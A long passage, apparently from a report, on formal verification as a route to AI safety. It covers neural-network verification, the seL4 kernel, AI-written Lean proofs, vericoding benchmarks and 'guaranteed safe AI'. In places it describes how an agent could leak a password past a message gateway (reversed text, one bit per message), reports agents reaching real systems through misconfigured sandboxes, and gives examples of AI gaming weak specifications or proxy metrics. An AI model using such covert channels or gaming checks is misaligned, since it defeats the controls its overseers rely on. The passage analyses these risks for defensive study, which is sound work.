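The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company relying on it would have to run the network many times for each customer's image. In return, the method works on a network of any size. But it is hard to apply to a chatbot, because there is no obvious way to add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence, and a chatbot's possible answers do not fall into a few fixed categories.

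### Why language models are harder

A frontier language model is far larger than any network in the competition. It is also a transformer, a kind of network that multiplies calculated values together and uses more complicated functions than ReLUs, which makes tight bounds harder to find. For one set of competition problems, the designers therefore used tiny image-classifying transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

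A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the whole network again for each one. A proof about the next token covers only one step of an answer that may have thousands.

Text also makes the environment hard to describe. A range of pixel values describes slightly altered images reasonably well, but sentences with the same meaning don't form such a simple range. The competition includes a set of 1,080 text problems, some about people asking a chatbot whether it is human and others about medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the versions. Verifiers have to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model that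 produced the numbers. A user's wording may also fall outside the box if the designers didn't think of anything like it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to real language models by examining GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text could change the model's prediction of the next token. The method estimates the possible effect of a change and multiplies part of the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at one size of change, but searches found cases in which certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated these cases but lowered the certified share to 40%.

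This is apparently not a strict proof, because the researchers chose the factor by checking samples. They found no wrong certificates among 150 samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model, each checked at three sizes of change. Even if they had fixed the factor in advance, this result would only put wrong certificates below about 2% of samples, by the rule of three. Other researchers are still working on strict bounds for transformers, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

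### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Without an explanation of how a network works, a verifier has to treat it as a large set of arithmetic operations. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a network's parts produce its behaviour, and their explanations might make proofs shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

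One way to prove how often such a model is right is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. If a researcher discovers that the model gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could check these two steps separately. It would check that the larger number in each pair receives more weight, and that the model copies each number correctly. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions, though the proof must also allow for any inexactness in the explanation.

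*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. The researcher writes a program that takes the model's parameters and the explanation, and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The researcher wants the bound to be close to the true accuracy and the proof to take little computing. A poor explanation leads to a weaker bound or a longer proof, so the method also tests how well the researcher understands the model.

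Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better shortens proofs about it. But their transformers had only one layer and lacked components found in ordinary language models. The researchers also could not significantly shorten one part of the proof. The main obstacle was small differences between the explanation and the model that follow no pattern, which they call "structureless errors". A proof has to cover the case where all these errors point in the same direction. If there are 100 errors of 0.01 each, the worst-case total is 1, although errors in random directions would typically add up to about 0.1. In a model with many layers, the worst-case total could become so large that the bound is useless.

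They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. That could make the method practical for larger models, but it would remove much of the reason for wanting a proof, since attackers look for unusual cases. Even a model proven right on 99.9% of inputs can fail on every input an attacker chooses.

### No formula for "harmful" or "honest"

Verification requires a formal specification of the property to be proved, which more computing power would not provide. The ACAS Xu properties are a few inequalities between numbers with a physical meaning, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of harm or honesty. Instructions for growing a bacterium may be harmless when given to a biology student but dangerous when given to someone who already has the other pieces of a plan. To specify honesty, a researcher would have to define what the model represents as true and compare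 its answer with that.

A developer could instead use a second network, and the specification might be that this harm classifier gives every answer a score below 0.1. This is precise, so a verifier could in principle prove it, but the proof would be about the score, and any dangerous answer that the classifier mistakenly passed would satisfy the specification. A proof based on the grading model in the invented biological-weapons review, for example, would include that model's errors.

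Seshia and colleagues met the same difficulty with self-driving cars. They could not see how to specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, so they suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object, a property that can be stated without referring to the network that recognises objects. The coding agent's seller could similarly try to prove that the software around the model blocks forbidden connections, whatever the model does.

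This approach shifts some of the difficulty to modeling the environment. In rush-hour traffic, engineers may not be able to list everything that matters, let alone predict it. If their model allows almost anything to happen, the verifier will report many failures that could never occur on a real road. Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify assumptions under which the car is provably safe, and have the car check while driving that they still hold. For example, a car might assume that no nearby vehicle exceeds a certain speed. If one did, the proof would no longer apply, and the car would need a safe response, such as handing control to a simpler backup system that engineers have also verified.

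### The open problems of 2020

An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described formal verification of machine learning as still in its infancy and listed three problems for researchers to solve. The table compares these problems with the work described above.

| Open problem in 2020 | Progress by 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications suited to AI, with the mathematics to support them | VNN-LIB 2.0, a precise language for stating properties, including ones that involve several networks | Specifications of harm and honesty |
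| Ways to verify those specifications | Fast branch and bound, which solves most of the competition's problems | Strict proofs about large language models |
| Networks that are easier to verify, designed by machine-learning and verification researchers together | Training methods that make proofs easier | Networks that are both easy to verify and as capable as ordinary ones |

Researchers have made the least progress on specifications. With VNN-LIB 2.0, they can state more kinds of property, but they still have to know which property they want. The appendix warned that most properties that make a system dependable had no formal specification, and that work on robustness was too immature to support claims about security. The competition now covers much more than robustness, including whether a network that plans the output of power stations respects the limits of the transmission lines, and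 whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. In both cases, engineers already had equations for what they wanted.

Progress on networks that are easier to verify is more encouraging, but proofs remain slow. When researchers used α,β-CROWN to verify six specially trained image classifiers on 10,000 images each, it failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues call this a bottleneck for the field, because better training is of limited use if nobody can complete the proofs.

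## Proving the software around a model

A developer can avoid these slow proofs by verifying the ordinary software that limits what the network can do, instead of the network itself. Programmers wrote that software line by line, and a rule such as "send only to these addresses" is much easier to state precisely than "be harmless". In Seshia and colleagues' terms, the model becomes part of the environment, and the proof has to hold whatever the model does.

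Several kinds of software can limit what a model does. Isolation stops programs on one computer from reading or changing each other's data. Access control determines which files and devices each program may use. A permission check examines each tool call (a model's request to run a program, such as an email client) before the program starts. Developers can also try to prove properties of the code a model writes, which customers may run for years after the model writes it.

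Even simple rules must be specified carefully. If an agent may read only the files in a folder called "project", a check that tests only the start of the file's path would allow "project/../passwords", which on most computers leads outside the folder. The specification must therefore refer to the file the computer actually opens. A permission check also achieves little if a permitted tool can run any command the model types, so such a tool needs to be isolated as well.

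### A rule about approved addresses

The seller of the coding agent claims that it cannot send data outside an approved network. Suppose every message has to pass through a small program, the gateway, which receives a message *m* and an address *a*. If *a* is on the approved list, the gateway sends *m* to *a*. Otherwise it discards *m*. The specification is that, for every *m*, *a* and time *t*,

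Sent(*m*, *a*, *t*) → *a* ∈ Approved(*t*).

In words, whenever the gateway sends a message to an address, that address is on the list at that moment.

The proof works by induction on the number of requests. Before the first request the gateway has sent nothing, so the rule holds. Suppose it holds after *k* requests. If the next request names an approved address, sending the message does not break the rule, and if it names any other address, the gateway sends nothing. The rule therefore holds after *k* + 1 requests, and so after any number. This argument makes no assumption about the model, so it covers requests that no tester would think of. For real code, the engineers would also have to prove that nobody can change the list of approved addresses between when the gateway checks the address and when it sends the message.

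| Event | Does the proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The agent asks the gateway to send a password to an unknown address | Yes |
| The agent sends a password or harmful instructions to an approved address | No, because the rule does not cover content |
| An approved website republishes what the agent sent | No, because the rule covers only the first step |
| An administrator approves the wrong address | No, because the proof takes the list as given |
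| Another program on the computer has its own network connection | No, unless a second proof covers isolation |
| The gateway blocks every message | No, because a gateway that sends nothing obeys the rule |

The seller could add a rule that no message may contain a stored password. That rule is easy to specify, but the agent could write the password backwards. A stricter rule might allow only two messages, "build succeeded" and "build failed". The agent could then no longer send code, but it could still leak data. Each message carries one bit, so 96 of them could spell out a 12-character password. No rule of this kind captures "harmful content" in general, for the same reason that nobody can specify it for a network.

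### The seL4 kernel

The gateway also depends on the operating system, because a program that could overwrite the gateway's memory could add addresses to its list. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory and access to hardware. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. A team in Sydney completed its main proof in 2009, covering about 8,700 lines of C code. The work took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

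The main proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. The seL4 project has since added proofs of other properties for some versions of the kernel. One shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Others show that a program cannot change another program's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources, or obtain its confidential information. On such a kernel, the seller could run the agent's unverified software next to the gateway without letting it interfere with the gateway.

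The project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The project is reporting on its own work, but this contrast within one kernel is good evidence that the proofs helped. Independent evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers tested a 2011 version for about six years of processor time and could not make it produce wrong code, but they did get wrong code from every other compiler they tested.

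The proofs rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. The table applies the main ones to the coding agent.

| Assumption | How the agent's limits could fail if it is false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts with the wrong permissions |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty memory chip changes a permission |
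| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | A network card with a faulty driver overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | The agent's program signals a secret to another program by varying how long it takes to run |
| The proof-checking software checked this proof correctly | The kernel has a bug that the proof should have excluded |

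The project's developers consider the last assumption very likely true, and advise anyone worried about the proof to look at the other assumptions. They acknowledge that the assumption about timing is definitely false, so the secrecy proof holds only for the channels in the model.

Users can also lose the guarantees through configuration. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the versions to which the proofs apply, but developers can easily build others. June Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that running on a verified kernel does not by itself make a system isolated. If the seller accidentally gives the agent's program permission to write to the gateway's memory, the kernel will correctly enforce that permission. In some versions, developers can describe the intended permissions in a special language and a verified program sets up the system to match,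 but the description itself can still contain mistakes. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real systems, and a proof that assumes correct configuration does not rule out that kind of failure.

Labor is the other obstacle. At the rate of the original proof, proving 100,000 lines of code would take about 230 person-years. The seller would do better to put the essential checks in a few thousand lines, prove those correct, and isolate the rest of the code.

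### Where bugs remain in verified systems

Most software depends on more unverified parts than seL4 does. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each had 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and proof.

Fonseca et al. found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers, returned wrong results to users or invalidated the guarantees. When Jones (2017) posted this summary to a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017) replied that it could mislead on its own and quoted another passage, in which Fonseca et al. reported finding no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, after more than eight months of looking. All the bugs were where the verified code interacted with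 something else.

| Location of the bugs | What this part does | How a fault there can defeat a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States what the system should do | The proof establishes a weaker property than users expect, for example without a guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |
| Shim layer | Connects the verified code to the operating system and network | The operating system behaves differently from what the proof assumes |
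| Auxiliary tools | Run the verifier and report its result | A script reports success when the verifier has not finished its work |

The proofs did exclude protocol bugs, so the study is not evidence that verification failed, but it shows where a developer with a verified system should still test. For the gateway, a tester would send malformed messages to the code that reads them and deliberately add errors to the program to check whether the verifier detects them.

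### Trusting a proof that an AI wrote

Proofs would take people less work if AI wrote them, but a language model can produce a convincing proof that is wrong. A proof checker removes the need to trust the author. Lean, a programming language for writing both mathematics and software, includes one. An AI writes the statement and a proof, often using automated procedures called tactics. Each tactic produces a detailed proof in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to the Lean manual, a mistake by the AI or a tactic leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes this design as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

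Users still have to trust the checker. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. A separately written checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could have exploited both at once. Independent checkers therefore reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. They matter for AI-written proofs because training may reward a model for getting proofs accepted by any means.

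Checking a proof can also take a powerful computer. Anthropic used AI to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 65 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author, a mathematician, ran out of memory trying to check the proof on his own machine. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

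No proof checker can determine whether the statement being proved is the one people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version in which the numbers may also be zero. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

A Lean expert would notice this error in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since a garbled version would probably be false. A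 successful proof is less reassuring for software, where a mistake often weakens the specification and so makes it easier to prove.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive chatbot service. That estimate appears to exclude translating the results into Lean. People would have needed many years to write so many formal proofs by hand, so the release is good evidence that such proofs are becoming easier to produce.

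According to Xena, about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026). They also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though people and programs can still translate particular texts correctly. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument, according to Hindustan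 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). For a safety claim, a different argument would not matter as long as the statement was right. It would mislead only people who relied on the written explanation to understand why the system was safe.

### How often AI can write verified code

In software, the AI has to write a program as well as a proof about it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on this task, which they call vericoding. Each model received a formal specification and wrote the code and proof. If the verifier rejected them, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in all. A script rejected answers that used known tricks, such as a command telling the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove.

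| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, a language designed for verification | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The headline results are in the right-hand column, but the other column is more relevant to a developer who uses one model. Dafny automates much of the proof, while Verus has to account for details of real computers, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. The models had probably seen more mathematics than software in Lean. The tasks were small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code. The best result on the easier task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

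In 2026, models' success still varied widely with the task. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to add specifications and proof hints to 110 Dafny programs, and the models succeeded on 98.2% of them within eight attempts. C programs, which manage memory directly, were much harder. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models produced 2,727 C functions, and VeriFast, a verifier for C, accepted 31.4%. The rate was 24.6% when the models started from a description in ordinary language and 39.9% when they started from the most complete input.

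AI succeeds least often when it has to write the specification, the code and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes VCG, a system of several AI agents that does all three. On 687 Rust coding problems, 7.79% of its attempts succeeded from start to finish. The paper cites earlier results of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. VCG had more chances to repair its work, so the comparison does not show how much its design helped. Passing tests is also much easier than proving code correct. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems with code that passed the tests approached 100% as the AI made more attempts, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly.

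AI can now verify some useful programs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct in Lean. For example, they proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that files get smaller.

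*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip with 105 million automatically generated runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found bugs outside the proof, as Fonseca et al. did. One serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that runs every Lean program. Another was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could crash the program by listing a false, enormous size for its contents.

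### Proofs of the wrong property

A verifier can accept a program that does not do its job. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so the proof is valid even though the program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues use this example to distinguish whether the verifier accepted the proof from whether the proof was about the intended behaviour. A single "verified" rate does not show this difference.

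Researchers reproduced an earlier method for writing verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. But 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had checked, for instance, that the program would finish running, but it took the examples of correct output as assumptions and did not have to prove them.

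Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted samples referred to a property defined in a separate specification file. This figure is less informative, because a programmer can write a good postcondition without such a file. VCG, their own system, always uses one, so the measure also favours it. Even with VCG, 11.5% of verified programs in one set of Rust problems and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that the specifications missed part of the task, though some failures could come from faulty tests or from software outside the proof.

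Specifications written by people have gaps too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions to their benchmark and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language. The models had solved the tasks as written, so the success rates overstate how often they solved the intended tasks.

Developers can test a specification before anyone proves that a program meets it, by checking whether it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, it should accept 7 and reject 0. In the Dafny study with 110 programs, such tests exposed every defective specification, though the researchers note that this requires good tests. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites another 2026 experiment in which running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI judge had missed.

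The seller of the coding agent could use the same method on the gateway. A reviewer would list messages that the gateway should block and check that the specification forbids each one. A password sent to an approved address would show the gap in the specification, because the rule allows it. The seller would then have to decide whether to forbid it. The answer is not obvious, because the agent may need to send a password to a customer's own login server.

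## Proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees

The proof about the gateway covers where messages go but not their consequences. Proving something about consequences requires a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to supply such a description, along with a proof or a numerical limit on the risk.

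### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system, as these proposals define it, has the usual parts of formal verification, adapted to cover the consequences of the system's actions. A model of the environment, called a world model, predicts those consequences, and a safety specification defines which are acceptable. A verifier calculates how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a result that others can audit. The specification should reflect society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

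The formal definition has four parts:

- A policy π chooses the system's next action based on everything it has observed and done so far.
- A world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is hurt.
- A verifier *V* calculates ψ(π, *m*), or a range that contains it.

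The system qualifies if the verifier's answer falls within a permitted range, for example above 0.9999.

The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers can't put a probability on everything. They may know how often clouds reduce the output of a solar farm, but have no idea how likely someone is to sabotage it. The specification then has to hold for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in the same way, by listing what people might do without predicting which they will do. This is cautious, but a long list makes it hard for any useful system to meet the specification, since a car that had to be safe whatever a pedestrian did could hardly drive past one.

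The definition accepts several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A verifier can also prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as one in a million per year. Where neither is possible, the definition accepts an estimate that approaches the true limit as the computer keeps running. This is much weaker, because after a week of computing the estimate could still be far off and nobody would know by how much. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on their scale, where the user knows how much the verifier has left unchecked, so a system can meet the definition without having a strong guarantee.

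They rank each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table condenses the three scales.

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1–2: human judges' intuitions, or a written rule that an AI interprets | 1–5: tests, including automated attacks |
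| Middle | 2–3: models of cause and effect, partly machine-made; at level 3, experts have audited them fully | 3–5: hand-written rules for limited properties, or rules with some learned or AI-written parts | 6–7: estimates that become exact only after unlimited time |
| High | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 8–9: known coverage after a limited time, or a proven limit on the probability of failure |
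| Top | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The gateway's rule comes close to the top level for world models because it holds whatever happens outside the computer. A rule about infections could not work that way, because whether someone falls ill depends on biology. A high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would prove a fact about a simulator that nobody understands.

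### A controller for a small power grid

Suppose an island uses a large battery to keep the frequency of its electricity supply close to 50 hertz (Hz). Every second, a neural network reads the frequency and sets how much power the battery supplies or absorbs. The design has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes this combination for physical systems. The numbers below are invented.

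Engineers at the grid company write the world model, perhaps with help from an AI, and outside experts check it. Let *x* be the difference between the frequency and 50 Hz, *u* the change the battery causes in one second, and *w* the change from everything else, such as customers switching on their kettles. One second later the difference is

*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *w*.

The engineers conclude from past records that *w* stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The regulator writes the specification, which requires *x* to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

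The verifier then only has to prove that whenever *x* is between −0.5 and 0.5, the neural network chooses a *u* that puts *x* + *u* between −0.4 and 0.4. Adding *w* can move the result by at most 0.1, so *x*′ is also between −0.5 and 0.5. So if the frequency starts within the limits, it is still within them after one second and, by the same argument, after every later second. Existing verifiers could probably prove this quickly for a small network, because it has a single input with a narrow range.

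A real grid has far too many variables for an engineer to find suitable limits by hand. Ammann plans to train a second neural network to produce a "neural certificate", a function with properties that imply the grid is stable. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. The check is still a proof about a neural network, so the size limits described earlier apply.

The assumption about *w* is the weak point. Suppose a disturbance exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at most ε in any second. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model has this chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so even with ε = 10⁻⁸ the guaranteed probability for a whole year is only 73%. To support that value of ε, by the rule of three, the engineers would need about 300 million seconds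 (nine and a half years) of records without a disturbance above 0.1. The island may install many more solar panels in that time, which could make the older records unrepresentative.

So the engineers still have a statistical problem, but it now concerns the grid instead of the neural network. This is an improvement because electricity demand does not change in response to testing, as an AI model's behaviour might.

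While the grid is running, the monitor calculates *w* every second from the measured frequency. Suppose a power station fails and *w* is −0.25. The frequency may still be within its limits, but the world model was wrong, so the guarantee no longer applies. The monitor switches control to the backup, which can disconnect customers or generators. The engineers have proved that the backup keeps *x* between −1 and 1 for disturbances of up to 0.3. The main controller always brings *x* + *u* within 0.4 of zero, so a single shock of up to 0.6 leaves the frequency in the range the backup can handle. A larger shock could take the frequency out of that range before the backup could act.

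Dalrymple and colleagues want backups of this kind because many systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot safely be switched off. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier.

This arrangement would not catch every failure. A broken frequency meter could give both the controller and the monitor false readings. The specification also covers only frequency, so the backup could disconnect a hospital without violating it. The regulator would have to think of that and add a rule.

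### The argument that only proof is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues regard guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that includes testing. Two of the paper's co-authors had earlier taken a stronger position. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is probably the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their argument runs as follows:

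1. A computer has a finite number of states. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must therefore be a way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. If the AGI or its user is malicious, it will exploit it.
3. Such an opponent can fake evidence and manipulate people's beliefs, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.
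4. Humanity therefore needs computers and machines whose safety rests on explicit proofs that other machines can check.

In one proposal, AI would discover algorithms, write them as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a specification. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and chips would not run code without a valid proof. As with proofs in Lean, nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would face such a check at every stage, from the software that designs the virus to the machine that makes its DNA and the drone that spreads it.

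The first step of the argument is sound for a mathematical model of a computer, but it concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found it. A system without a known proof may still have no flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that unproven infrastructure could turn out to be safe, but object that people would have to make decisions without knowing whether it was. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it shows only that proof is the only *guaranteed* path, not that it is the only path.

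An attacker can also exploit something the mathematical model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to hardware, including sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. The proofs would then depend on a model of the physical world.

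### Modelling disease and manipulation

In the best-known critique of both papers, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody can write that model for the harms people fear most. Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain faults in the landing software's code would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

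Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, a developer would have to simulate a human body over a period of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that biologists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

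Manipulation may be even harder to rule out. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a developer would have to model the minds of its readers without knowing who they are or whether they will see the answer in a private email or a political speech. Even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

A reader of Dickson's post objected that the proposals are narrower than this. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest DNA synthesis machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which a developer could attempt by comparing each order with a list of known pathogens. But another of their examples is an AI system that verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Checking against a list takes little knowledge of biology but misses unknown viruses. The broader check would catch them, but it requires the knowledge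 that Dickson says is missing. Dickson's claim that most advocates expect failure rates of zero is less fair, since the formal definition accepts any proven limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. If an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate prediction is possible. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

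The last of these is right, and it is a good reason to write even imperfect world models. But for an unfamiliar virus, a model that reflects the real uncertainty might allow anything from almost no risk to a pandemic, and the verifier would then have to reject nearly every new sequence. The reply about dangerous AI does not account for the fact that an attacker has to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while the world model used for defence has to be accurate enough to rule out every harmful plan.

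In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro also disputed Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete formal rules. Omohundro replied that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. One commenter offered to bet at high odds that some everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. More usefully, the same commenter argued that nobody could use quantum theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure, without having seen it happen. Even complete physical laws would therefore be of little help to a verifier if nobody could calculate what they imply for a cell.

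*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on another worry, that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This problem seems minor by comparison, because Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict outcomes, so the specification has to define which ones are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and each situation a default value, which represents what people could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

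Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the patient gets worse, an outcome with a value of 0.3. The default is 0.7, and better advice would have led to 0.8, so by this definition the chatbot caused harm. If someone had set the default at 0.2, because patients with this disease usually do badly, the same advice would not count as harmful. The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default, and that is the most contentious judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

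A developer could use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of patients who return to hospital. This may work until a capable AI system finds a way to lower that number without reducing harm, for example by discouraging sick people from going back. Learning the specification from human choices has a similar weakness, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

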